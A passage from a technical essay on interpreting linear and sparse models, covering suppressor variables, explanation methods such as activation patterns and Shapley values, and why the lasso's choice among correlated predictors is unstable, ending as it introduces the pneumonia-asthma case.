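Two well-known paradoxes have the same structure. In Simpson's paradox, an association that holds in a whole population reverses inside every subgroup, as it does for the vaccine in the invented town. Lord's paradox, which Frederic Lord published in 1967, concerns students' weights at the start and end of a year. Suppose the men average 70 kg both times and the women 60 kg both times, so that sex has no association with weight change. Suppose also that students who start 10 kg above the average for their sex end, on average, only 5 kg above it. Men who start at 65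 kg then end at 67.5 kg on average, and women who start at 65 kg end at 62.5 kg. A model that holds starting weight fixed therefore gives sex a coefficient of 5 kg, although neither group's average changed. Lord's two imaginary statisticians disagree about which result shows the effect of the university's food, and they can't settle that by arithmetic.

### Signal plus noise

Stefan Haufe and colleagues brought suppressors into the debate about machine learning in 2014, with examples from brain imaging. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, restate the basic case. One feature contains a signal mixed with a distractor, and another contains only the distractor:

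x₁ = a₁ × signal + d₁ × distractor

x₂ = d₂ × distractor

The outcome is the signal. The weights 1/a₁ on x₁ and −d₁/(a₁d₂) on x₂ cancel the distractor and recover the outcome perfectly. The weight on x₂ can have either sign and can be larger than the weight on x₁.

They suggest a medical case in which the signal is a disease and the distractor is sex. Suppose a blood marker reads one unit higher in people with the disease and three units higher in men than in women, and the disease is equally common in both sexes. The best formula for predicting the disease is the marker minus 3 × male. The male term removes the effect of sex from the marker, but because its weight is the largest and is negative, a doctor might conclude that being male protects against the disease. If an auditor deleted the term for fairness, the formula would give men higher risk scores than equally healthy women.

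Haufe and colleagues' remedy for linear models is to convert the weights into what they call an activation pattern. The analyst multiplies the covariance matrix of the features by the vector of weights:

pattern = Cov(x) × w

Each feature's entry in the pattern is its covariance with the model's output. For the suppressor in the two-feature example, this is 0.6 × 0.94 − 0.56, which is zero, and for the number of rooms it is +0.4. Both entries equal the feature's original correlation with the outcome. This is always true for ordinary least squares, because the errors are uncorrelated with the features. This limits what the method adds here, since an analyst could have listed those correlations before fitting any model.

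The pattern is more informative for models that don't reproduce the correlations exactly, such as penalised ones, but it no longer removes the suppressor completely. With a moderate penalty, the lasso gives the informative feature a weight of about 0.69 and the suppressor a weight of about −0.31. Their pattern values are 0.5 and 0.1, because the shrunken weights don't fully cancel the distractor. Brain-imaging researchers use the conversion regularly. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied it to models trained on two groups of people, and the converted weights from the two models correlated at 0.73.

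### Sparse models and GAMs

The activation pattern reflects a general rule that a method should give a feature nonzero importance only if the feature is statistically associated with the outcome. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) call this the statistical association property in *Explainable AI needs formalization* and treat it as a minimum requirement. A feature can be associated with the outcome without affecting it, for instance because of a confounder.

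Like coefficients, many methods for explaining black boxes fail the requirement. One is permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and measures how much worse the predictions become. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) prove in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* that permutation importance assigns importance to a suppressor whenever the noise in the two features is correlated. Shuffling the suppressor makes the predictions worse because the model can no longer subtract the distractor.

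Haufe and colleagues extend the criticism to models that people call interpretable by design. They argue that a sparse model has fewer features to investigate, but that a feature with a nonzero weight could still be a suppressor. The two-feature example supports their argument. Under a heavy penalty, the lasso uses only x₁. As the penalty falls, the weight on x₁ grows, and once that weight passes 0.375, the lasso adds the suppressor with a negative weight. An analyst who chooses the penalty for accuracy will normally keep the suppressor because it raises R² so much.

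For GAMs they cite a 2025 result by Benedict Clark and others. The problem carries over because a linear model is a GAM whose curves are straight. Haufe and colleagues describe a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age, while blood pressure itself rises with age. A GAM for this disease would contain a curve that falls with age, because a given blood pressure is more worrying in a younger person. A reader who looked only at that curve would think older people were safer. This also affects the advice in favour of "editable" GAMs, since a specialist who flattened the curve because age is irrelevant to the disease would make the predictions worse.

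Haufe and colleagues conclude that even simple models have no single interpretation unless the reader knows how the data arose. The same two weights would mean something else if the features were independent, because each would then add its own information about the outcome. Their conclusion is convincing for statements about the world, but less so if the reader wants to know only how a formula reaches its result.

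### The extension to non-linear models

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) adapts the activation pattern to non-linear models. Its method, PatternLocal, first uses an existing technique to approximate the model near one case with a linear formula. It then regresses the features of nearby training cases on the formula's output, which gives a local version of the pattern.

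In a small example, s₁, s₂ and d are independent. The features are x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, and the outcome depends on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. The best model computes (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which equals s₁s₂. Near any given case, its linear approximation has weights on x₁, x₂ and x₃ proportional to s₂, s₁ and s₁ − s₂, respectively. The weight on x₃ is therefore almost never zero, although x₃ contains no information about the outcome. PatternLocal reduces the importance of x₃ to zero because the contributions through x₁ and x₂ exactly offset the contribution from x₃'s own weight.

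The exact zero depends on using the covariances of the whole data set. In a very narrow neighbourhood, the features vary almost independently, and the method returns something close to the original weights. Users have to choose a neighbourhood narrow enough for the linear approximation to hold but wide enough to preserve the correlations. Gjølbye and colleagues report that, on images where the relevant features were known, the method gave irrelevant features less credit than competing methods did.

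Suppression may not be the main problem with explanations of images, however. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in photographs, some with a watermark. Five popular methods assigned high importance to the watermark whether or not it was related to the animal, and even when no training photograph had one. The presence of a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance of the watermark's area, while its relationship to the animal explained at most 3%.

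### True to the model or true to the data?

Defenders of coefficients can reply that the formula does use the suppressor, since raising its value by one unit and leaving the other features alone changes the prediction by exactly its weight. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right measure depends on what the user wants to know.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides a prediction among the features. It reveals a case's features one at a time, records how much each changes the expected prediction, and averages these changes over all possible orders. Two versions differ in how they treat features not yet revealed. The interventional version draws their values without regard to the revealed ones. For a linear model, it gives each feature its weight times its distance from the average, bⱼ(xⱼ − mean), so it amounts to reading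 the coefficients. The observational version draws values that usually occur with the revealed ones, so it spreads credit among correlated features. It can even assign importance to a feature that the model doesn't contain. In a linear model of five-year mortality without body mass index, this version still gave body mass index some importance, because it correlates with waist circumference and the other inputs.

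Chen and colleagues tested both versions on a model of loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by importance and replaced up to ten of them with their average values, starting with the most important. The predicted risk fell much further when they used the interventional ranking. An applicant who wants a different decision needs to know what this model does, so the explanation should be true to the model. Their other test used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, and the observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes. A biologist cares about the genes rather than one lasso model, so the explanation should be true to the data.

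The distinction is useful, but a method that is true to the data in Chen and colleagues' sense can still assign a nonzero value to a suppressor that has no association with the outcome. In the example with weights of 0.94 and −0.56, the suppressor's observational value is 0.17x₁ − 0.28x₂. For someone with an average x₁ and an x₂ one standard deviation above average, this value is −0.28, half of what the coefficient would give.

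Even a coefficient that is true to the model can mislead someone who acts on it. The loan experiment changes one entry on a form and holds the others fixed, but when people change one of their circumstances, they may also change others. Haufe and colleagues give an example where x₁ = y − x₂, so the best formula for y is x₁ + x₂. If someone actually raises x₂ by one unit, x₁ falls by one unit and the prediction doesn't change, even though the coefficient of 1 on x₂ correctly describes the formula's arithmetic.

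### When one-variable measures fail

Martin and Haufe show that judging each feature only by its own association with the outcome, the simplest way to avoid suppressors, can miss features that predict the outcome only in combination. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent, each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and Y = X₁X₂. Knowing either feature alone leaves Y equally likely to be +1 or −1, but knowing both determines Y. Martin and Haufe's own version uses values of 0 and 1, which doesn't quite work because learning that X₁ is 1 raises the chance that Y is 1 from a quarter to a half.

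With values of ±1, the example is also a problem for the statistical association property. Neither feature is associated with Y on its own, so by that rule neither could be important. A plain linear formula would leave both out because neither helps as a separate term. A neural network would include them, and so would a formula in which an engineer had defined their product as a feature.

Martin and Haufe therefore want a measure that takes account of the other features without crediting suppressors, and they argue that this requires causal knowledge. In their main example, a patient has eaten breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Glucose depends on C, the grams of carbohydrate eaten, and on Y, which is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise:

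glucose = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + noise

The noise has a standard deviation of 10, and 15% of patients have diabetes. It follows that the best possible prediction is a short formula:

log-odds of diabetes = 0.4 × glucose − 0.16C − 43.7

For a patient with a glucose reading of 130, the probability of diabetes is about 99% after a breakfast with 20 grams of carbohydrate, 21% after 60 grams, and below 0.1% after 100 grams. The weight on carbohydrate is negative because a large breakfast can explain a high reading without diabetes. Someone who didn't know what had raised the glucose might conclude from the minus sign that a big breakfast protects against the disease.

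Glucose is a collider here, a variable with two causes. Breakfast and diabetes are unrelated among patients in general but related among patients with the same glucose level, because a patient with high glucose who skipped breakfast is more likely to have diabetes than one who ate. Any coefficient estimated with a collider held fixed can reflect this kind of association.

Martin and Haufe's measure, cc-Shapley, keeps the structure of the Shapley value but assesses each feature as if somebody had set the others to their values by intervention. A patient's glucose level would reveal nothing about diabetes if it had been set by injection, so breakfast gets no importance. Glucose gets more importance, because its reading is easier to interpret once the breakfast is known. In a simulated example with body mass index, ordinary Shapley values made a high index appear to lower the risk of diabetes,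 and cc-Shapley restored the expected direction.

When Y = X₁X₂ and both features are causes, the measure assigns importance to both. It therefore handles the two cases that simpler methods get wrong, but it needs a diagram of what causes what. Martin and Haufe acknowledge that this diagram is usually hard to get and often requires an expert. The amount of computation also grows quickly with the number of features. With 20 features, each one can be combined with more than 500,000 sets of the others, and each set requires fitting two models. For a score with three terms, an expert could simply ask which inputs affect which.

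### What sign constraints cost

Another remedy is to forbid sign reversals. Ustun and Rudin describe a proposal in which experts choose the permitted signs. Chatterjee and colleagues instead take the signs from the data, using a method called uniLasso. It first fits a separate regression for each feature and uses that regression to predict held-out cases. It then combines these predictions with a lasso that allows no negative weights, so each feature either keeps the sign it had alone or drops out of the final formula. Chatterjee and colleagues argue that when there are many features, many models predict about equally well, so an analyst may as well choose one whose signs make sense.

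With two features, forcing b₂ to zero lowers R² by b₂²(1 − r₁₂²). This is a small drop of 0.02 in the house-price example, but in the suppressor example it is 0.20, more than a third of the variance the model explained.

On real data, uniLasso mostly loses little accuracy compared with the lasso. In the British genetic data, it used 38% fewer variants for height, and R² fell from 0.713 to 0.707. For body mass index, it used 43% fewer, and R² fell from 0.119 to 0.103. Accuracy hardly changed for the two diseases. The sign constraint can't explain most of the loss for body mass index, because only 0.3% of the lasso's signs had flipped. UniLasso also penalises features with weak individual slopes more heavily.

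Chatterjee and colleagues also built a case in which their method, uniLasso, fails. They set x₂ = x₁ + noise and y = x₁ − 0.5x₂ + further noise, and uniLasso's prediction error was about twice the lasso's. They describe x₂ as having a positive slope on its own, but its covariance with y works out to exactly zero, so it is a classical suppressor. Without x₂, the model can't remove the noise that x₂ brings into y, and the error variance rises from 0.25 to 0.5. To fix this, they run an ordinary lasso on uniLasso's residuals, which recovers much of the accuracy but allows reversed signs again.

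In the breakfast example, an expert who is sure that carbohydrate doesn't protect against diabetes might forbid a negative weight, and the breakfast term would then drop out. Suppose a clinic sets its threshold halfway between the average readings of people with and without diabetes. With the breakfast term, it would misclassify about 2% of each group, compared with about 8% without it. The expert was right about diabetes, but the negative weight corrected the glucose reading and didn't imply that carbohydrate was protective.

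For this reason, a better repair when the causes are known is to build the correction into the feature. If adjusted glucose is defined as the reading minus 0.4 for every gram of carbohydrate at breakfast, the formula becomes 0.4 × adjusted glucose − 43.7. It has one positive weight and makes exactly the same predictions as before. A nurse can explain it to a patient. But somebody first has to know that breakfast raises glucose, and a person who didn't know would see the same two weights in the original formula.

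## Which of several correlated predictors does the lasso keep?

Correlation can reverse the sign of a feature's coefficient and also affect which features the model includes. Readers of a short model are likely to assume that a missing feature doesn't matter.

Identical features are the extreme case of correlation. Suppose a data set records floor area in both square metres and square feet. Once standardised, the two columns are the same, so the prediction depends only on the sum of their weights. If the best sum is 0.3, the lasso could put 0.3 on one column and nothing on the other, 0.15 on each, or 0.1 on one and 0.2 on the other. All three options give the same predictions, and they have the same penalty because the absolute values of the weights add up to 0.3. Weights with opposite signs, such as 0.5 and −0.2, would also give the same predictions, but their penalty is higher (0.7 instead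 of 0.3).

The lasso therefore has no unique solution here, and the result depends on the software. A program that starts with every weight at zero and adjusts them one at a time gives the whole 0.3 to whichever column comes first in the file. Ridge regression always splits the weight evenly, because two weights of 0.15 have a sum of squares of 0.045, half that of a single weight of 0.3.

### Two features that are nearly the same

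Near-duplicates are more common than exact copies. Suppose x₁ and x₂ correlate with the outcome at 0.52 and 0.50, and with each other at 0.95. All three variables are standardised, and the lasso minimises half the average squared error plus λ times the sum of the absolute weights. This puts λ on the same scale as a correlation, and a feature enters the model when its covariance with the remaining errors exceeds λ.

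With a penalty above 0.52, the model is empty. Below that, x₁ enters with a weight of 0.52 − λ. The covariance of x₂ with the remaining errors is then

0.50 − 0.95 × (0.52 − λ) = 0.006 + 0.95λ

This is less than λ until λ falls to 0.12, so the lasso keeps only x₁ for every λ between 0.12 and 0.52. At λ = 0.2, the weight on x₁ is 0.32.

In another sample, the two correlations are reversed, 0.50 for x₁ and 0.52 for x₂. At the same penalty, the lasso keeps only x₂, again with a weight of 0.32. Two people who each saw a different one of these formulas would draw opposite conclusions about which feature matters, even though the features predict almost equally well. In the first sample, least squares explains 27.0% of the variance with x₁ alone, 25.0% with x₂ alone and 27.1% with both.

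How often the lasso keeps each feature depends on the sample size. Suppose the true correlations are 0.52 and 0.50 and the data are normally distributed. At a penalty of 0.2, the lasso keeps only x₁ in roughly 55% of samples of 100 cases, both features in 35%, and only x₂ in 10%. With 1,000 cases, it almost never keeps only x₂, but it still keeps both in about a third of samples.

### When more data doesn't help

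In the near-duplicate example, a large enough sample determines which feature the lasso keeps. But the lasso can make mistakes that no amount of data will correct. In *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, Zhao and Yu (2006) assumed that the outcome is a weighted sum of a few features plus noise. They asked when the lasso would find exactly those features, with the right signs, as the sample grew.

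The answer is almost entirely a matter of what they call the irrepresentable condition. Take a feature that is irrelevant, meaning that its true weight is zero, and regress it on the relevant features. Multiply each coefficient cₖ from that regression by the sign of the relevant feature's true weight βₖ, and add up the results. For every irrelevant feature, the total must be between −1 and 1:

| Σₖ cₖ × sign(βₖ) | < 1

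If the condition holds with some margin, the chance of selecting the right features approaches 100% as the sample grows, provided the analyst reduces the penalty at a suitable rate. If the condition fails, no choice of penalty guarantees this. With only two features, the condition holds unless they are perfectly correlated.

Zhao and Yu's example of a failure has three features and 1,000 cases. The features x₁ and x₂ are independent, and e is separate noise:

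x₃ = ⅔x₁ + ⅔x₂ + ⅓e

y = 2x₁ + 3x₂ + noise

Here x₃ is irrelevant because it doesn't improve predictions once x₁ and x₂ are known. The total for x₃ is ⅔ + ⅔ = 4/3, which is too large. As the penalty falls from a high value, the lasso adds x₃ before either relevant feature and never removes it.

The feature x₃ enters first because its covariance with the outcome is 3.3, compared with 2 for x₁ and 3 for x₂. It stays because using it lowers the sum of absolute weights. One unit of weight on x₃ adds 1 to that sum, but it approximately replaces two-thirds of a unit on each of x₁ and x₂, which lets the lasso remove 4/3. Even with unlimited data, a penalty of 0.1 would give weights of 1.7, 2.7 and 0.3 instead of the true 2, 3 and 0. When Zhao and Yu changed the true weight on x₁ to −2, using x₃ would have shrunk the weight on x₂ but enlarged the weight on x₁ by the same amount, so the lasso could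 leave x₃ out.

A stable choice is therefore not necessarily correct. An analyst who refitted this model on many large samples would find x₃ in the formula every time and might take that as proof that x₃ belongs there.

Zhao and Yu generated 1,000 random correlation matrices for each of several problem sizes to see how often the condition holds:

| Number of features | One in eight relevant | One in four relevant | Half relevant |
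|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 73% | 34% |
| 32 | 83% | 22% | 1% |
| 128 | 43% | under 1% | 0% |
| 256 | 20% | 0% | 0% |

Real data are not random matrices, so these percentages are only a rough guide. Low correlations guarantee the condition, but with five relevant features, every correlation between features has to be below about 0.11 for the guarantee to hold. Zhao and Yu mention one fix, which is to run the lasso and then search through subsets of the features it kept. In their example, the search would find that x₁ and x₂ predict as well without x₃. The search is practical only when the lasso keeps few features.

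### How much do real selections vary?

A study of house prices shows how much the lasso's choice of predictors can vary between samples of the same population. In *Machine Learning*, Mullainathan and Spiess (2017) took 51,808 owner-occupied homes from the 2011 American Housing Survey, each described by 150 variables. They randomly divided the homes into ten groups and fitted a separate lasso to each, using the same penalty so that tuning could not cause the differences.

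Each group had about 5,000 homes, a large sample compared with those used for most medical scores. Even so, Mullainathan and Spiess found few variables that the ten models used consistently. Every model left out more than half of the variables, and one model often used a variable that another omitted, yet R² stayed roughly constant across the groups. They attribute this to variables substituting for one another, since variables such as a house's floor area and number of rooms carry much of the same information.

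Their main lasso model did not use the number of dining rooms, but they warn against concluding from this that dining rooms don't affect prices. An ordinary regression would show large standard errors when the data can't separate two correlated variables, whereas the lasso normally reports only a zero coefficient for the variable it drops.

Other methods of selecting features have this problem too. Breiman (2001) considers an analyst who wants the best linear regression with five of 30 features. There are about 140,000 possible sets of five, and many of them generally have errors within 1% of the lowest. Breiman calls this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which four people give different accounts of the same crime. To illustrate it, he writes out three equations that could be this close in accuracy. Only x₈ appears in more than one of them, with a weight of −0.6 in one equation and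 −13.2 in another. An exhaustive search would avoid the lasso's bias towards substitutes that incur a smaller penalty, but it would still have to choose among such equations based on tiny differences in error.

Two published lists, of 70 and 76 genes, both predicted whether a patient's breast cancer would spread, but they shared only three genes. Liat Ein-Dor and colleagues reanalysed the data behind the 70-gene list in 2005. They found that other sets of 70 genes predicted about equally well, and that the top-ranked genes depended heavily on which patients the analysis included. In 2006 they estimated that researchers would need several thousand patients for two such lists to share half of their genes. These studies ranked genes by their individual correlation with the outcome and did not use the lasso.

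Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that if many different models are equally good, modellers can't determine which one generated the data. Rudin's 2018 essay against black boxes argues that when many models predict about equally well, there is a good chance that at least one of them is interpretable. Both points seem right. When many models predict well, it is easier to find a short one, but harder to justify reading it as a description of the world.

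### A limit on feature rankings

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved a general result about ranking correlated features by importance. They define three properties that a ranking might have:

- It is faithful to a model if it places one feature above another whenever the first has greater importance in that model.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure can produce.
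- It is complete if it has no ties.

The main assumption, called the Rashomon property, is that for any two features in a correlated group, the procedure can produce one model in which the first feature is more important and another in which the second is. Under this assumption, no ranking can have all three properties.

The worked example shows why. One sample gives x₁ a weight of 0.32 and x₂ a weight of zero, and the other sample gives the reverse. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say x₁. If the ranking is also stable, it puts x₁ first for both models, which is unfaithful to the model that uses only x₂. The same argument proves the general case, and Caraker and colleagues also checked that proof by computer.

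Under the theorem, no list of the most important features can be both free of ties and accurate for every model the procedure might have produced. An accurate ranking for one particular model is still possible, so the theorem doesn't contradict Rudin's claim that a sparse formula shows its own calculation. The proof needs only one pair of conflicting models, so it doesn't establish how often models conflict. In the worked example, conflicts are common with 100 cases and very rare with 1,000. Fitting a lasso twice to the same data normally gives the same answer, so the assumption that models conflict can hold for the lasso only when the data vary or the solution is not unique.

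Caraker and colleagues also state that the lasso keeps exactly one feature from each correlated group, however weak the correlation. This is too strong, since in the worked example the lasso keeps both features at any penalty below 0.12. Their evidence on practice comes from other kinds of model, for which importance rankings were unstable under retraining in 68% of the 77 public data sets they surveyed. They recommend averaging each feature's importance over at least 25 separately trained models and reporting a tie when the averages do not clearly differ, which gives up a complete ranking for a more stable one.

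### Spreading the weight over the group

Most remedies for the lasso either keep correlated features together or try to make the choice among them less arbitrary. The elastic net, which Hui Zou and Trevor Hastie introduced in 2005, keeps them together by adding a ridge penalty to the lasso's:

half the average squared error + λ₁ Σ |bⱼ| + (λ₂/2) Σ bⱼ²

The absolute values still set some weights exactly to zero. The squares make it cheaper to divide weight between similar features than to load it onto one. In the worked example, with both λ₁ and λ₂ equal to 0.2, the weights are about 0.18 and 0.10. The other methods compare as follows:

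| Method | Weights on x₁ and x₂ | Weights if the correlations swap |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.46 and 0.06 | 0.06 and 0.46 |
| Lasso, penalty 0.2 | 0.32 and 0 | 0 and 0.32 |
| Ridge, penalty 0.2 | 0.28 and 0.20 | 0.20 and 0.28 |
| Elastic net, both penalties 0.2 | 0.18 and 0.10 | 0.10 and 0.18 |

Zou and Hastie proved a limit on how far apart two such weights can be. For standardised variables and two weights of the same sign, on the scale used here, it is

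|b₁ − b₂| ≤ √(2(1 − r₁₂)) / λ₂

where r₁₂ is the correlation between the features. For identical features the limit is zero, so their weights must be equal. For features that are merely similar, it can be very loose. In the worked example it allows a difference of 1.58, although the actual difference is 0.08. With only two features, both in the model, the exact difference is more informative:

b₁ − b₂ = (r₁ − r₂) / (1 − r₁₂ + λ₂)

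Here r₁ and r₂ are the features' correlations with the outcome. Without the ridge penalty, a difference of 0.02 between these correlations is divided by 0.05, so the weights differ by 0.4. With the ridge penalty, it is divided by 0.25, so the weights differ by only 0.08. The ridge penalty also makes the selection much steadier. In samples of 100 cases, the elastic net keeps both features about 95% of the time.

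The elastic net produces a longer formula and has a second penalty to tune, and its even split of the weight is partly an artefact of the method. Suppose only x₁ has a true weight, and x₂ correlates with the outcome at 0.494 only because it resembles x₁. Given these exact correlations, the lasso leaves x₂ out at every penalty, while the elastic net gives x₁ a weight of 0.19 and x₂ a weight of 0.09.

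The elastic net can also make the lasso's systematic mistakes worse. In Zhao and Yu's example with unlimited data and a lasso penalty of 0.1, adding a ridge penalty of 0.2 raises the weight on the irrelevant x₃ from 0.3 to 1.2, which is more than the 0.9 on the relevant x₁. An analyst would see a stable set of three features and might conclude that x₃ mattered more than x₁.

In the group lasso, which Ming Yuan and Yi Lin proposed in 2006, the analyst first assigns each feature to a group. For each group, the penalty is λ times the square root of the number of features in it, times the square root of the sum of their squared weights. Like the ordinary lasso penalty, this has a corner at zero, but only where all the weights in the group are zero, so the group enters or stays out as a whole. In the worked example, x₁ and x₂ would enter together once λ fell below 0.51.

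This works well when the groups are obvious, such as a set of yes-or-no features that together record a house's region. It helps less when the analyst doesn't know which features belong together. A variant called the sparse group lasso can also remove individual features within a group, but Nouraie, Zhu and Muller (2025), in *A Stable Lasso*, point out that it too typically needs the groups in advance and takes more computing. It also goes back to selecting some members of a group over others.

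### Selecting by repeated votes

Instead of changing the penalty, an analyst can repeat the selection and see which features keep appearing. Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann introduced this idea as stability selection in 2010. It has four steps:

1. Draw a random half of the cases.
2. Run the lasso on that half and note which features it keeps.
3. Repeat many times, for example on 100 random halves.
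4. Keep the features that the lasso selected in more than a set share of the runs.

Under mild assumptions, this limits the number of false selections. It also gives the reader a selection rate for each feature, and a rate of 95% supports a stronger claim than one of 55%.

The weakness of stability selection is that correlated features split the vote. In *Cluster Stability Selection*, Faletto and Bien (2022) consider an important variable that nobody has measured directly but that has several equally good proxies. Test scores, for example, are imperfect measures of academic ability. If the lasso picks one of ten proxies at random in each run, each is selected in about 10% of runs. With a threshold of 60%, stability selection would reject all ten, even though every run selected one of them.

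Faletto and Bien proved a version of this for two equally good proxies for an unmeasured variable and a third, less useful feature. They assume that the noise in the proxies shrinks as the sample grows and that the unmeasured variable's weight is neither too small nor too large. The lasso then selects one of the proxies first, with equal probability for each, and the weaker feature second. Because the proxies are equally good, more data doesn't determine which one comes first. The weaker feature therefore gets more votes than either proxy, although a proxy would predict better.

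They also simulated 200 cases with 100 features: ten proxies that each correlated at 0.9 with the unmeasured variable, ten features with weak effects, and 80 noise features. Each proxy predicted better than any feature that wasn't a proxy. Many of the weak features still got more votes than the proxies, and at most model sizes stability selection predicted worse than the plain lasso.

Their solution, cluster stability selection, counts votes for clusters of highly correlated features, which the analyst identifies from prior knowledge or from the data. The analyst runs the lasso on random halves of the data as before, and a cluster gets a vote whenever the lasso selects at least one of its members. If the cluster passes the threshold, the analyst replaces its members with their average in the final regression. The average can give more weight to the features that the lasso selected more often.

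In the example with ten proxies, the cluster's votes would add up to nearly 100%. Averaging the proxies also cancels some of their noise. If their errors are independent, the simple average correlates with the unmeasured variable at about 0.99, compared with 0.9 for each proxy alone. Dropping all but one feature from a correlated group before fitting, as is commonly advised, loses this noise reduction. It makes the formula tidy only by moving the arbitrary choice of feature to an earlier step.

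The analyst still has to interpret the average. A mean of ten test scores is easy to explain, but a weighted mean of the activity of ten genes is an engineered feature that needs its own explanation. The method also depends on the clusters. If a cluster contains both a relevant feature and an irrelevant one that correlates with it, the analyst can't tell from the votes which one matters.

### Reporting a set of candidates

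A more direct response is to report that one of several features matters and that the data can't show which. Gao Wang and colleagues designed SuSiE ("sum of single effects"), published in 2020, to do this in genetics, where researchers often want to know which of many neighbouring variants on a chromosome affects a trait. If x₁ is identical to x₂ and x₃ is identical to x₄, the data can support at most a statement such as "x₁ or x₂ has an effect, and x₃ or x₄ has an effect". Selecting a single pair, such as x₁ and x₃, would overstate what the analyst knows.

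SuSiE assumes that the outcome depends on a small number of effects, each belonging to exactly one feature. It estimates one effect at a time. It subtracts its current estimate of the other effects from the outcome, then calculates the probability that the effect belongs to each feature. It cycles through the effects until the estimates settle. For each effect, it then lists features from most to least probable until their probabilities add up to a chosen level, such as 95%. This list is called a credible set, and if the model's assumptions hold, it has at least that probability of containing a feature with an effect.

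Suppose that exactly one of the two features in the worked example has an effect, and that neither is more likely in advance. In a sample of 100 cases with correlations of 0.52 and 0.50, the probability is roughly 80% for x₁ and 20% for x₂, so the 95% credible set contains both. If the correlations stayed the same in a larger sample, x₁'s probability would pass 95% at a little over 210 cases. The credible set is much more informative than a single nonzero weight because it shrinks only when the data distinguish the features.

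The probabilities depend on the assumption that the right feature is in the data. If x₁ and x₂ are only proxies for an unmeasured variable, the claim that one of them has an effect of its own is false. A credible set can also be large. A geneticist may be glad to have only 30 variants to test in the laboratory, but a doctor can't use "one of these 30 measurements" as a term in a bedside score.

### Decorrelating or ranking first

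Two recent proposals try to make the lasso's choice more stable by adding a step before it runs. The first removes the correlations between features. Nouraie and colleagues describe an earlier method that does this by adapting Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation. The classic Gram–Schmidt procedure leaves x₁ as it is and replaces x₂ with the part of x₂ that x₁ can't predict. In the worked example, this remainder has a correlation of only 0.02 with the outcome, so a lasso with a penalty of 0.2 drops it and keeps x₁. If the procedure starts with x₂ instead, the remainder of x₁ has a correlation of 0.14, and the lasso drops that. The result depends on the order of the features, so the method needs a good way to choose it. The method also alters the original variables, as Nouraie and colleagues note. "The part of floor area that the number of rooms doesn't predict" is harder to understand than "floor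 area".

Their own method, the stable lasso, keeps the original features but penalises them unequally. It first ranks all features with a method related to ridge regression, which takes account of the correlations among them. It then multiplies the penalty for each feature by

1 − 1/rank

The top-ranked feature has no penalty, the second has half the usual penalty, the third two-thirds and the tenth nine-tenths. Nouraie and colleagues report that this weighting made selections more stable on simulated and real data. The method doesn't require grouping the features and takes little more computing than the ordinary lasso. They acknowledge that its accuracy depends on the initial ranking.

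That dependence matters for near-duplicates. With two features, a ridge ranking puts x₁ first whenever x₁ has the higher correlation with the outcome, so the ranks swap in samples where x₂ has the higher correlation. In samples of 100 cases from the worked example, at a penalty of 0.2, the stable lasso would keep only x₁ about 77% of the time and only x₂ about 23%. Two samples would select the same features more often than with the ordinary lasso, which sometimes keeps both. But the stable lasso would drop x₁, the better predictor, in 23% of samples, compared with about 10% for the ordinary lasso. The method is more promising when a relevant feature is correlated with irrelevant ones that the ranking can reliably place below it.

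### When any member of the group will do

Which predictor the lasso keeps matters little to people who use the model only to predict. If x₁ and x₂ carry almost the same information, a formula with either one predicts about as well as a formula with the other. The ten house-price models used different variables and predicted about equally well, and in Faletto and Bien's simulation any one of the proxies was a good choice. A buyer who wants an estimate of a house's value doesn't need to know whether the formula could have used the number of rooms instead of floor area.

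Because several formulas perform about equally well, the analyst can choose the one whose inputs are cheapest to collect or easiest to explain. For example, a hospital might prefer a blood pressure reading to a laboratory test that predicts equally well.

The reply assumes that the correlation will last. Two laboratory tests may be interchangeable in the data used to build a score, but if the hospital replaces the machine for one of them, only the formula that uses that test will become less accurate. Keeping both tests, or their average, spreads this risk. Breiman describes a related case in which researchers averaged many four-feature models that predicted whether chemicals were toxic. The average was more accurate and more stable than a single model. But each model could choose a different four of the 15 available features, so the averaged formula may no longer be short.

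The reply also fails when someone uses the formula to give reasons. Caraker and colleagues describe a credit model in which income and the debt-to-income ratio are strongly correlated. Retraining the model could make income the most important feature about half the time and the debt ratio the other half. American lenders have to tell applicants why they refused them, so the stated reason could change when the model is retrained, even if the decision did not. A lender who treated the two features as a group could tell the applicant that income and debt together counted against them, and that the model can't reliably show which counted more.

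## Why did a pneumonia model learn that asthma lowers the risk of death?

In the mid-1990s, a program that searched hospital records for rules found that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients, although doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia. Rudin and colleagues cite the case as an example of how a generalized additive model (GAM) can help analysts troubleshoot complicated data. The case also shows that a doctor could fully understand a term in a model and still harm patients by acting on it.

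### A search for patients who could stay at home

The program was part of a University of Pittsburgh project on the cost of health care. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the aim as identifying pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. Ideally, the model would need only a few facts about a patient and be simple enough for a doctor to work out on paper. The records came from 78 American hospitals and covered 14,199 adults with pneumonia, of whom 10.86% died. Clinical experts chose 46 features that might predict death, including age, asthma and blood test results.

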